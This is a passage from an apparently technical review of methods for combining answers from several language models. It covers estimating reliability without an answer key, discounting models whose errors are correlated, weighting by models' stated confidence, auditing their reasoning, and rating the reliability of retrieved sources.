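Rozza and colleagues tried to relax the independence assumption. Their extension gives each question a "lure", a wrong answer that may attract a whole group of models at once, and estimates how susceptible each model is to it. The nine models did give the same wrong answers more often than independent errors would produce, but the extension still lowered accuracy, by 0.6 points when models were grouped by training lineage and by 0.4 points when all nine formed a single group.

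The estimation can also settle on an absurd solution in which the strongest models are unreliable and have negative weights. With one answer per model, this happened every time the starting reliability was 0.3 instead of 0.6, and accuracy fell to about 9% or lower. The absurd solution fitted the unlabelled answers better than the sensible one, so a reviewer couldn't have rejected it by comparing their fit.

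Small pools were especially prone to collapse. When the team treated each model's eight answers as a single piece of evidence, 58 of the 84 possible three-model pools collapsed, to an average accuracy of 15.8%. Counting the eight answers separately prevented this in every pool they tried from the standard starting point. The team could also detect most failures without an answer key, by checking whether the weighted result matched the most common answer on fewer than 40% of questions. This check caught 54 of the 58 failures and raised two false alarms.

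These results are encouraging for small models on questions with short answers, but they don't establish that the method would work for five large models writing research reports. Such models may rely on the same web pages, and their answers don't fall into four options. Drawing eight answers from each model also takes a lot of compute when every answer is a long report. On the multiple-choice questions, the team could take the samples from probabilities each model had already computed, without generating more text.

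### Pairwise agreement and question-specific weights

Ai and colleagues estimate reliability from second-order information, a table of how often one model gives each possible answer, given another model's answer. Building the table doesn't require an answer key. One of their rules, OW-L, fits the reliabilities that would best reproduce the table, much as the reliabilities of A, D and E were calculated from their three agreement rates. It then applies the log-odds weights.

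Ai and colleagues also propose Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP), which reverses an older method from research on human crowds. The older "surprisingly popular" method chooses the answer that more people give than the group predicted, and it works when experts know something that most people get wrong. Ai and colleagues prove that, for independent models that are no worse than guessing, this method does worse on average than a majority vote. ISP predicts each model's answer from what would have followed if the other models had answered differently.

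In one example, four models choose between two options. Two of the models are always right and two guess at random. Majority vote, with ties broken at random, is right seven times out of eight, the surprisingly popular method three times out of four, and ISP every time. The OW-I rule provisionally treats ISP's choices as correct, scores each model against them, and converts the scores into log-odds weights.

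On real data the gains were modest. Using four models from different families (including GPT-4o), OW-L and OW-I both scored 90.37% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 89.32% for the majority vote and 91.02% for the best single model. On a maternal health charity's task of predicting which women would drop out of a phone information programme, the two methods scored 85.78%, compared with 85.24% for the majority vote. The gain over majority voting was often larger with weaker models, and ranged from 0.54 to 14.20 points across all the combinations the team tested.

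Shared mistakes remain a serious problem for these rules. Ai and colleagues examined 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. The majority vote was right on 17.2% of them and the two log-odds rules on 24.8%. In the reference-site example, OW-L would go wrong much as Dawid–Skene does, because A and B agree on every question. If their errors were independent, that could happen only if both models were always right or both were always wrong.

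*SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024) lets the weights depend on the question. It studies panels of models that judge other models' work by choosing between two verdicts, such as "correct" and "incorrect". A small additional language model, GPT-2, reads the question and learns to predict how the judges will vote. In doing so, it also learns to estimate the right verdict and gives each judge two skill scores, one for how often the judge identifies correct answers and one for how often it identifies incorrect ones. In one version, SkillAggregation-X, these scores can change with the question. The method then combines the estimate with the judges' votes using Bayes' theorem. A penalty during training is meant to stop overconfident judges from dominating.

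With ten small judges on a test of spotting invented content in dialogues, a majority vote scored 76.2%, Dawid–Skene 76.8% and SkillAggregation-X 81.1%. Some of the improvement came from GPT-2 itself, because training it only to imitate the majority vote scored 78.8%. Gains on the other two tests were much smaller. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, SkillAggregation-X scored 68.8%, about a point less than the best individual judge. The team chose settings using 250 labelled examples, so the method still needed some labels. With only 1,000 training examples, SkillAggregation-X didn't reliably beat the majority vote.

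Rozza and colleagues ran all of these methods on their own pool, using the 1,440 multiple-choice questions. When each model gave a single answer, OW-L scored 71.3%, OW-I 71.6% and their jury 72.4%. These differences are small enough to be chance, so for now there is little reason to prefer one estimator over another in that setting. With full distributions, the jury scored 76.6% and SkillAggregation 73.2%. However, Rozza's team had to adapt SkillAggregation because its published code handles only two-way judgements, and a version adapted by its creators might have scored higher.

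### Self-reported confidence

All the weights so far describe a model's record over many questions. A reviewing system could also prompt each model to rate its confidence in its answer to the current question and use that rating as a weight. This takes little extra computation and works with commercial models that don't expose their internal probabilities.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of weighting votes by stated confidence. The team gave eight classification tasks to one model, gpt-4.1-nano, and drew 16 answers to each question. A majority vote over the 16 answers was right 73.1% of the time. Accuracy was 75.3% when votes counted 3, 2 or 1 depending on whether the model described itself as very confident, moderately confident or uncertain. It was 78.3% when the weight was the model's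 confidence score from 0 to 10. The team presents this only as an illustration. All the votes came from the same model, so the test doesn't show whether a reviewer can compare one model's 9 with another's.

The rest of their study gives reasons for doubt. Across 30 models, they compared the confidence each model stated with the probability it internally assigned to its chosen option. On individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. Many models reported almost the same high score every time, so a weighting rule can't use those scores to distinguish their reliable answers from their unreliable ones. Models trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use, had a larger gap between stated confidence and accuracy (0.287 on average, against 0.191 for models without that training). Adding praise, criticism or even irrelevant text to the prompt raised the scores without making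 them more informative.

Raw scores are therefore poor weights, but a reviewer can convert them into better ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking stated confidence against questions with known answers from the same task. If model D was right on 80% of the answers it scored 9, the system could use 0.80 as D's reliability for those answers and calculate the log-odds weight from that. Each model needs its own conversion, and using self-reported confidence this way still requires labelled questions.

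*Beyond Confidence* (2026), which studies models that search the web over several steps, points out that a model judges its own answer with the retrieved documents still in its context. A misleading page can therefore affect both the answer and the model's confidence in it. A, B and C might each report 9 out of 10 for 1931 because each had read a page that stated the date plainly. Their scores would then give extra weight to a single document that the vote had already counted three times.

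## Discounting models that make the same mistakes

The log-odds rule counts every vote as separate evidence, so it gives A, B and C full weight for a date they all took from one document. Better estimates of their reliability wouldn't fix this. The reviewing system also needs an estimate of their error correlation, the tendency of two models to be wrong on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer.

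### Why models err together

Different developers train their models on much of the same text, so if many web pages give the wrong year for a bridge, several models can each learn the wrong year. Models from one developer usually have more in common. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) note in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that models from the same family tend to share training data, architecture (the model's internal design) and ways of failing. Some are built on the same base model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a Llama model that reads images and a related text-only Llama model gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

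A developer may also train a model on the outputs of another developer's model, which is called distillation. The new model can then learn the old one's mistakes. Outsiders can't always tell when this has happened. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

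Models can make the same mistake when a question has one especially plausible wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When the right option was "both" or "none of the above", the models tended to choose a concrete, plausible option instead. All 15 missed a question about the composition of Colombia's Congress, probably for this reason. A few other questions were unfair. Some depended on a 2014 resolution that the prompt didn't include, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Models can all miss such questions without sharing a flaw, but these errors still raise their measured error correlation.

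### Two measures of shared error

Counting how often two models agree isn't enough, because good models agree whenever both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore look only at the questions that both models got wrong, and measure how often the two gave the same wrong answer. They used stored answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions). They then used regression to estimate how much of the agreement went with a common developer, a common architecture and higher accuracy:

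| Agreement when both models are wrong | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from random choice among wrong options | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Average over all pairs of models | 60% | 42.3% |
| Increase for a common developer | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase for a common base architecture | not estimated | 7.6 points |
| Increase if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

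The last row adds up three of the regression's coefficients, one for each model's accuracy and one for the combination.

On HELM, the correlation between models' errors rose much more with high accuracy than with a shared developer, while on the Hugging Face leaderboard the two effects were of similar size. Picking one model from each of five firms is therefore a weak safeguard against shared errors if all five are very accurate. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, more accurate models again had more correlated errors, but the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

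Kim and colleagues say a weakness of their measure is that it treats all wrong answers alike. Some wrong options are nearly right, and accurate models may rule out the implausible ones and then choose the same nearly right one. Part of the increase would then come from the options offered rather than from a shared gap in knowledge, though the effect on a vote is the same either way.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define a similarity score that uses every question and adjusts for accuracy:

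similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is how often the two models would match if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it gives the options, so a model that splits 51 to 49 between two options counts as close to one that splits 49 to 51, even though their top choices differ. If only the final answers are available, the chosen option gets probability 1. Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would match, assuming each spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options.

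Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.20 × 0.20 / 3, or 1.3%, so their expected agreement would be 65.3%. If they agree on 85% of the questions, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.57. Independent models would score 0, and models that agree less often than that would have a negative score.

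Goel and colleagues calculated this score for 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same band from other developers, to reduce the influence of distillation and of developers that keep training the same model. Similarity still rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, and nobody has established what does. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Switching to a different architecture may not be enough to avoid it.

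Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier on multiple-choice questions. The results show how alike models are when they answer from memory, whereas A, B and C share an error because of the pages they retrieved.

### How many votes a correlated panel is worth

Suppose N models each answer correctly with probability p, and any two of them have error correlation ρ. Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between two models' records of right (1) and wrong (0) answers, so Kim's 60% can't be used in its place. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the variance of the share of correct votes in three steps:

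1. Each vote has variance p(1 − p), which gives N × p(1 − p) for all of them.
2. Each vote also varies together with the N − 1 others, which adds N(N − 1) × ρp(1 − p).
3. A share is the total divided by N, so its variance is the sum of these two amounts divided by N².

The result is:

variance of the vote share = p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With independent models the variance would be p(1 − p) / N. The effective number of models is the number of independent models that would give the same variance as the correlated ones:

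effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 15 models have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, the effective number of independent models is 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.5) = 15 / 8, or about 1.9. Adding another 85 models with the same correlation would raise it only to 1.98. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

Measured values are often this low. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and found that the panel was worth about two independent votes. The study counted any departure from the majority of 100 human annotators as an error, so an unusual but defensible reading that several models shared would count as a shared error. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 13 small open models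 and found that 30 answers from the same model had an effective number between 1.07 and 1.53. They explain that in this setting ρ reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty. A model tends to get an easy question right every time and a hard one wrong every time, so repeated answers add little.

The calculation has to use the models' errors, not their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models provided roughly 1.6 independent evaluations, because the number of votes per package varied about three times as much as it would have if the models were independent. This figure seems to be based on the models' answers. If so, five models that were always right would count as a single evaluation, since they would always vote together.

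The effective number describes how stable the vote is and doesn't directly measure its accuracy. Fifteen identical copies of a model that is right 95% of the time have an effective number of 1, and their vote is right 95% of the time. Fifteen independent models that are each right on 40% of yes-or-no questions have an effective number of 15, but their majority is right only about 21% of the time. The formula also assumes the same correlation for every pair. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies panels of judge models, distinguishes models that fail together everywhere from models that fail together only on one vulnerable group of items. A single average correlation can hide the second pattern.

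Turkmen and colleagues worked out what correlation does to accuracy. In their model of the problem, each language model has a hidden score on every question. Part of the score is common to all the models, the rest is its own, and the answer is wrong if the score falls below a threshold. If every model has accuracy α and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, then even an unlimited number of models combined in the best possible way has an error rate of

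Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time with a correlation of 0.5, the error rate can't fall below about 12%. At a correlation of 0.9 it can't fall below about 19%, which is hardly better than the 20% of a single model. (This ρ is a correlation between hidden scores, and it isn't interchangeable with the one in the effective number.)

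### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique and colleagues' October 2026 study shows the problem in fairly recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions from memory. Gemini scored highest, at 0.905. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, which would have ranked fifth among the individual models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with Kim's 60%, because the two teams may have counted differently. Questions that only one or two models missed could also raise the 87% figure.

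The vote beat the average model, which was about 75% accurate, by almost ten points. But 15 independent models of that accuracy would have had a correct majority about 98% of the time, so the vote missed most of the potential gain.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among the four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group as a whole "knows" the answer therefore seems too strong. Their conclusion that no way of combining the votes without supervision can recover the answer also seems too strong, because they compared the best model only with a plain majority vote, in which ten models scoring below 0.80 could outvote the four that scored above 0.85. Weights based on reliability would have reduced that problem, though they wouldn't have removed the shared errors.

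The team also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, right or wrong. The groups followed ability more than developer, and Claude Opus 4.5 ended up closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't establish that Opus and Gemini share more errors, because given their scores, Opus would agree with Gemini on about 79% of the questions and with Sonnet on about 71% even if all three erred independently. Testing for shared errors would require an accuracy-adjusted score like Goel's.

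### Choosing models for what they add

One remedy is to account for correlated errors when choosing models. Turkmen and colleagues prove that a reviewer who can use only five models should choose the five most accurate if their errors are independent. But when errors are correlated, the fifth most accurate model may add almost nothing to the first four.

Their method starts with the most informative model and adds one at a time. At each step it picks the model whose answers most reduce the uncertainty about the right answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. This reduction is called mutual information. The gain from a new model rises with its accuracy and falls if its answers mostly repeat those of the group. Surprisingly, the formula also has a term that increases the gain for correlated errors. If two models tend to fail in a predictable pattern, a combining rule that has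 learned the pattern can use one model's answer to interpret the other's.

The team tested this with a pool of 12 models on 4,183 medical exam questions, each turned into two true-or-false questions. They used 80% of the labelled questions to estimate the quantities and tested on the rest. In one run, the method chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in that order. Ranking by accuracy alone gave four OpenAI models in a row. Hidden-score correlations were around 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families.

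Averaged over all the runs, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, against 17.0% for the five most accurate. A third method, which rewarded accuracy and penalised any overlap in answers, levelled off at around 17.3%, because it selected weak models such as GPT-4.1-nano just for answering differently. Using all 12 models was also worse than using five. Twelve true-or-false answers can form 4,096 patterns, and the combining rule had to learn what each pattern meant from only about 6,700 questions.

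These gains are small. GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of 16.9% in the run described, so adding four more models lowered the error rate by only about half a percentage point. On general exam questions, the best groups had an error rate of 14.1%, against 14.9% for the same number of top-ranked models. The method also needs thousands of labelled questions, which few reviewing systems will have for their own subject.

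### Grouping related models

A remedy that takes less work is to reduce the weight of each model in a related group. If a group has g models with error correlation ρ, each model can keep 1 / (1 + (g − 1)ρ) of its weight, so that the group counts as its effective number of independent models. Three models at ρ = 0.5 would each keep half their weight and together count as 1.5 models.

A, B and C repeat the same document, so for the bridge question ρ is 1 and each keeps a third of its weight. Their combined weight falls from 2.54 to 0.85, while D and E's stays at 2.83. The probability of 1934 rises from 57% to 88%. The result is also much less sensitive to the accuracy of A, B and C, because each would have to be right more than 94% of the time, instead of about 72%, for 1931 to be the more probable answer.

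Grouping also makes better use of the votes. If the five models were equally reliable and A, B and C always copied the same site, the average correlation over the ten possible pairs would be 0.3. The five equal votes would then have an effective number of about 2.3, while merging A, B and C into one vote would leave three independent votes.

Deciding which models belong together is harder. Grouping them by developer would have missed text-unicorn and Palmyra. It's better to measure shared errors on questions with known answers, if there are enough of them. Even then, models may look related because the test mixes easy and hard questions, or because the answer key is wrong. When Fortuna and Bertalanič left out questions with implausible reference answers from a test of numerical estimates, the average correlation between different models' errors fell from 0.63 to 0.41. A reviewer who discounts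 models because of a faulty test throws away real evidence. Rozza and colleagues' attempt to model shared errors by training lineage, described in the previous section, slightly lowered accuracy.

A history of shared errors also can't show whether models copied from one source this time. A, B and C may come from three developers and have quite different error records, but still have read pages with a common origin, which only tracing the pages would reveal.

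### Comparing the reasoning where answers part

When models explain their answers, a reviewing system can compare the explanations instead of counting the conclusions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe a system that does this:

1. Software splits each explanation into short steps, such as one calculation or one factual statement.
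2. It merges steps that mean nearly the same thing, which produces a tree. Explanations that start alike share a trunk and separate where they first differ.
3. At each fork, a language model called the auditor reads the steps leading up to it and the next few steps on each branch. It checks facts, logic, assumptions and the conditions in the question, then picks a branch.
4. The system follows the chosen branches until it reaches an answer. It can keep more than one branch open, in case the auditor makes an early mistake.

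Ten explanations that make the same mistake thus become one branch, and the auditor judges the mistake once. The auditor still sees how many models support each branch, so it could favor the most popular one. To discourage this, the team trained it on pairs of right and wrong branches in which popularity did not reliably indicate the right one.

In one worked example, the models' majority answer to a problem about dividing pizzas was wrong. One branch mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes, and another added a person named Kate, whom the problem didn't mention. The auditor rejected both branches and reached the correct minority answer.

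The method beat majority voting by an average of 3.2 points across four ways of organising the models and four sets of questions. It was most useful when the majority was wrong and a minority was right. On school arithmetic it recovered the right answer in 65% of these cases, compared with 7% for an ordinary judge model that read the full explanations, and it kept 97% of the answers that the majority had right. The gap was much smaller on competition mathematics, with 82% for the auditor and 73% for the ordinary judge. Some of the difference may come from the auditor's training rather than the tree. The method also used fewer tokens (word fragments) per question than the ordinary judge, 973 compared with 1,762.

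All these models were small, and the advantage shrank with stronger models. On arithmetic, the gain over majority voting was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't help if every model follows the same wrong path or if none has the right answer.

If the models answer the bridge question with only a date, the auditor has no evidence to compare. The models would also have to state their evidence, for instance that A relied on a 2019 travel page and D on a newspaper report of the opening. The auditor could then compare the two kinds of evidence, but it would have to recognise that the pages A, B and C relied on were one source.

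### When wrong answers scatter

Voting can work well even when most of the votes are wrong. If A, B and C had each misremembered the date independently, they would probably have given three different years, and the two votes for 1934 would have been the largest group. (A rule requiring more than half the votes would still have accepted nothing.)

Fortuna and Bertalanič state that, as one model answers a question more times, the vote settles on its most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always be right. If it still gave the right answer 40% of the time but gave one wrong answer 45% of the time, a larger vote would make that wrong answer more likely to win.

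In their experiments, most models were told to answer first and explain afterwards. For these models, taking a vote over 30 answers instead of using one changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.0 points. Two models that reasoned before answering gained 7.2 and 2.8 points, and their answers to the same question were less correlated. Making a model's answers more random didn't make the vote more accurate. With Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the chance that at least one of 30 answers was right, but the extra variety consisted mostly of wrong answers.

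Whether combining models helps also depends on the type of question. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models from different developers, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On questions with a definite answer, mostly mathematics, the vote scored 39.8%, which was 7.8 points above the average member but 2.5 points below the best one. For rough numerical estimates, the system took the geometric mean of the five answers, which was typically wrong by a factor of about 28, compared with about 63 for the best single model. One model's overestimate can partly cancel another's underestimate, but two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question can't combine into a right one. Averaging wouldn't help with the bridge either, because the mean of the five answers is about 1932, a year that none of the models gave.

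## Rating the documents behind an answer

An answer that a model takes from a web page can be no more reliable than the page. Suppose A took 1931 from a travel page written in 2019, while D took 1934 from a newspaper printed the week the bridge opened. The two models' track records don't show that D had the better source. The reviewing system therefore needs a rating for each document, or at least for its publisher.

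### Four ways to rate a source

| Basis for the rating | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | A label such as "primary record", "study", "news report" or "forum post" | Good and bad sources share a type, and a label can be false |
| Published ratings | An organisation that has already assessed the publisher | Obscure publishers have no rating, and reputation may not match accuracy |
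| Track record | Claims by the source that somebody has checked | New sources have few, and the checked claims may not be typical |
| Agreement with other sources | Several sources on the same questions, with separate evidence | A source that alone is right looks wrong |

A document's type is the easiest of these cues to check. A primary record is something a participant or witness made at the time, such as council minutes. A study analyses evidence, and other researchers often review it before publication. A news report usually passes on what a reporter saw or heard, and anyone can write a forum post.

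That order is a reasonable default, but the best order depends on the claim. The reviewers of a study about bridge steel probably didn't check a passing remark about the year one bridge opened. A printed programme for an opening ceremony is a primary record, but its date is wrong if rain postponed the event.

Published ratings of news outlets save a reviewing system a lot of work. However, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* that many sources are too obscure to have a reputation, and that a good reputation doesn't guarantee accuracy. A single rating per outlet also gives its health advice and its local history the same score.

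### Short and long track records

A publisher's track record measures accuracy directly, but it needs a correction for the number of claims checked. If one publisher was right on 18 of 20 checked claims and another on 3 of 3, their raw rates are 90% and 100%, although three claims are hardly enough to rank the second publisher first.

The usual correction starts from a uniform prior, which treats every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before anyone has checked a claim. The estimate is then

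estimated reliability = (claims right + 1) / (claims checked + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record. The first publisher gets 19/22, or 0.86, and the second gets 4/5, or 0.80. Their log-odds weights are 1.85 and 1.39. A publisher with a perfect record would need six checked claims to overtake the first.

The estimates also differ in certainty. With 95% probability, the first publisher's reliability lies between 0.70 and 0.97, and the second's between 0.40 and 0.99. A publisher with no checked claims gets 0.50, which here means only that its reliability is unknown.

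A prior based on the type of source is sometimes a better starting point than the uniform prior. If earlier checks show that regional newspapers are right about 90% of the time, a system could start each newspaper with nine imaginary successes and one failure. A newspaper that was right three out of three times then scores 12/13, or 0.92, and one that was right 18 out of 20 times scores 27/30, or 0.90, so the short perfect record ranks slightly higher. As a newspaper's own record grows, it gradually replaces the starting value.

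### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services had to rate sources long before language models existed. The Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed around the time of the Second World War and NATO still uses, gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content:

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
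| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends on the source's history and competence, and the number depends on whether the report makes sense and fits what other sources have reported. A rating of 1 requires independent confirmation, which the three pages behind A, B and C couldn't provide for one another.

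Combining the two grades loses information. If a program counted A as 1 and E as 5 and averaged each pair, reports graded A5, C3 and E1 would all score 3, and the score wouldn't show which one needs more work. An A5 report comes from an excellent source but contradicts the other evidence. It may be a mistake or the first correct account, so it's worth another search. A C3 report is middling on both grades. An E1 report comes from a poor source, but other sources have already confirmed its claim, so a reviewer can use the claim without relying on that source.

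F and 6 mean that there is no basis for a judgement, so they are not low grades and have no natural place on a single scale.

People find it hard to judge the two grades independently. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested how 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts interpret the code. They also review earlier evidence that graders mostly choose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. In a 1975 study, US Army captains read reports with different grades and judged which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. They separately assigned each grade a probability. The two sets of judgements conflicted or gave no clear order in a third of cases. A more recent experiment found that analysts' ratings were less repeatable for mismatched grades such as A5 than for matched ones, though Kelly and colleagues warn that the scoring method may have produced this result.

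A reviewing system can grade the publisher and the claim more separately than a person can. One run could rate the publisher on its record, and another could compare the claim with the other evidence without seeing the publisher's name.

### Estimating sources and facts together

Often nobody has checked enough of a source's claims to measure its accuracy. Truth-discovery methods then estimate together how accurate each source is and which claims are true. They work much like Dawid–Skene, with sources in place of models.

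*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians. Two of them list Kenya for Barack Obama, so a majority vote gets his birthplace wrong. Truth discovery selects Hawaii, the answer from source 2, which is right about all six politicians.

However, the 18 answers don't contain enough information to prefer source 2 over source 3. Those two agree with each other on three politicians, each agrees with source 1 on one other, and all three sources disagree about Mahatma Gandhi, so swapping sources 2 and 3 would leave the pattern of agreement unchanged.

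One confirmed fact can break the tie. If we confirm that Gandhi was born in Porbandar, as source 2 states, source 2 matches the provisional answers on five politicians, source 3 on four and source 1 on two. With two candidate answers, the sources' log-odds weights are 1.61, 0.69 and −0.69, in that order, so Hawaii wins with a score of 1.61 to Kenya's 0.

The best-known large application is Google's. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, rated web pages by the correctness of the facts on them. The method works in four steps:

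1. Sixteen extraction programs read the pages and record facts in three parts, such as (the bridge, year opened, 1934).
2. For each page and fact, the method estimates whether the page really states the fact or an extractor misread it. A fact that several good extractors found is probably there.
3. It estimates the probability of each possible value. A page with accuracy A has the weight log(nA / (1 − A)), where n is the number of wrong values. This is the same formula as for models with several candidate answers.
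4. It sets each page's accuracy to the average probability of the facts the page states, updates the extractors' error rates in a similar way, and returns to step 2.

Step 2 matters because extraction errors were far more common than errors on the pages. In the team's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five extractors of mixed quality read the pages, and their readings tie at 12 for each nationality. After discounting the bad extractors, the method recovers the fact that four pages state American and two state Kenyan. If each page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible wrong values, each page has a weight of 2.7. The totals are then 10.8 for American and 5.4 for Kenyan, which gives American a probability of 99.5%.

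In a reviewing system, the language model acts as the extractor. If model E read a page that gives 1934 and answered 1943, the mistake should count against E, not the page. The page's errors and the model's errors also combine. If a page is right 80% of the time and a model reports dates from pages correctly 95% of the time, the model's answer is right about 76% of the time.

Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored the 119 million pages with at least five facts that the method classified as correctly extracted. They then checked ten facts from each of 100 randomly chosen websites with scores above 0.9, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Most of the other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, as when a site about Hindi films repeatedly states that a film is in Hindi. None failed because its facts were false.

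These scores measured accuracy, which was quite different from popularity. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on the links to it. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

Known facts helped here too. When the team set the starting accuracies using Freebase, a database of facts, the average squared error of the estimated probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. The method suits dates and birthplaces, but it can't rate a page's arguments, and it assumes each question has one true value.

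### Using the ratings in retrieval

A retrieval system normally ranks documents by how similar they are to the question, whoever wrote them. The simplest way to add reliability is to multiply the similarity by a weight for the type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this with weights they had set by hand:

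| Type of source | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

A blog post with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.40 and ranks below a study with a similarity of 0.45, which scores 0.43. The list also puts unknown sources below blogs, so missing information counts against a source. The Admiralty code avoids this by grading sources it cannot judge as F and unreliable sources as E.

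In the test, which used ten health questions and 120 documents, the share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. Since the weights don't depend on a document's topic, the relevant documents in this collection probably came mostly from the favoured types.

The effect on false information was much smaller. Ten of the documents contained misleading or false medical claims, and their share of the 50 results fell from 32% to 28% (16 to 14). It fell on four questions, rose on two and stayed the same on four. This was also a fairly easy test, because all ten documents carried low-weight labels. A false document planted with a peer-reviewed label would escape the penalty.

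Hwang and colleagues estimate the weights instead of choosing them. Their system, RA-RAG, keeps each source's documents separate and rates the sources like this:

1. A language model answers a set of test questions once per source, using only that source's documents.
2. A filter replaces any answer that the documents don't support with "I don't know".
3. The system groups answers with the same meaning and takes a weighted vote on each question, with equal weights at first.
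4. A source's reliability is the share of its remaining answers that match the winners. Its new weight is N times this reliability, minus 1, where N is the number of sources.
5. The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

The filter stops a source from getting credit for answers the model can produce without it. Given irrelevant documents, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model still answered correctly 26% of the time, and the filter cut this to 4%. In a test with four bad sources that covered few of the questions, leaving out the filter lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 49.0%.

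The main experiments used artificial sources. In one, there were nine, each covering about 60% of the questions. Good sources gave correct information 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. The system used 200 questions to estimate reliability and 1,400 others for the test:

| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Known reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
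| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

Weighting didn't help with one bad source, but with five it added 11.5 points, and the estimated weights worked as well as the true reliabilities. The method could still identify the good sources when seven of the nine were bad, because the bad sources seldom agreed. Each bad source picked its false answer at random from nine alternatives. Real sources that share a mistake would be much harder to tell apart from good ones.

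Asking every source about every question takes many model calls, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source, works down the list, and stops once four have supplied an answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Always using the four most reliable sources gave 68.9%, since a reliable source doesn't help when it has nothing relevant to the question.

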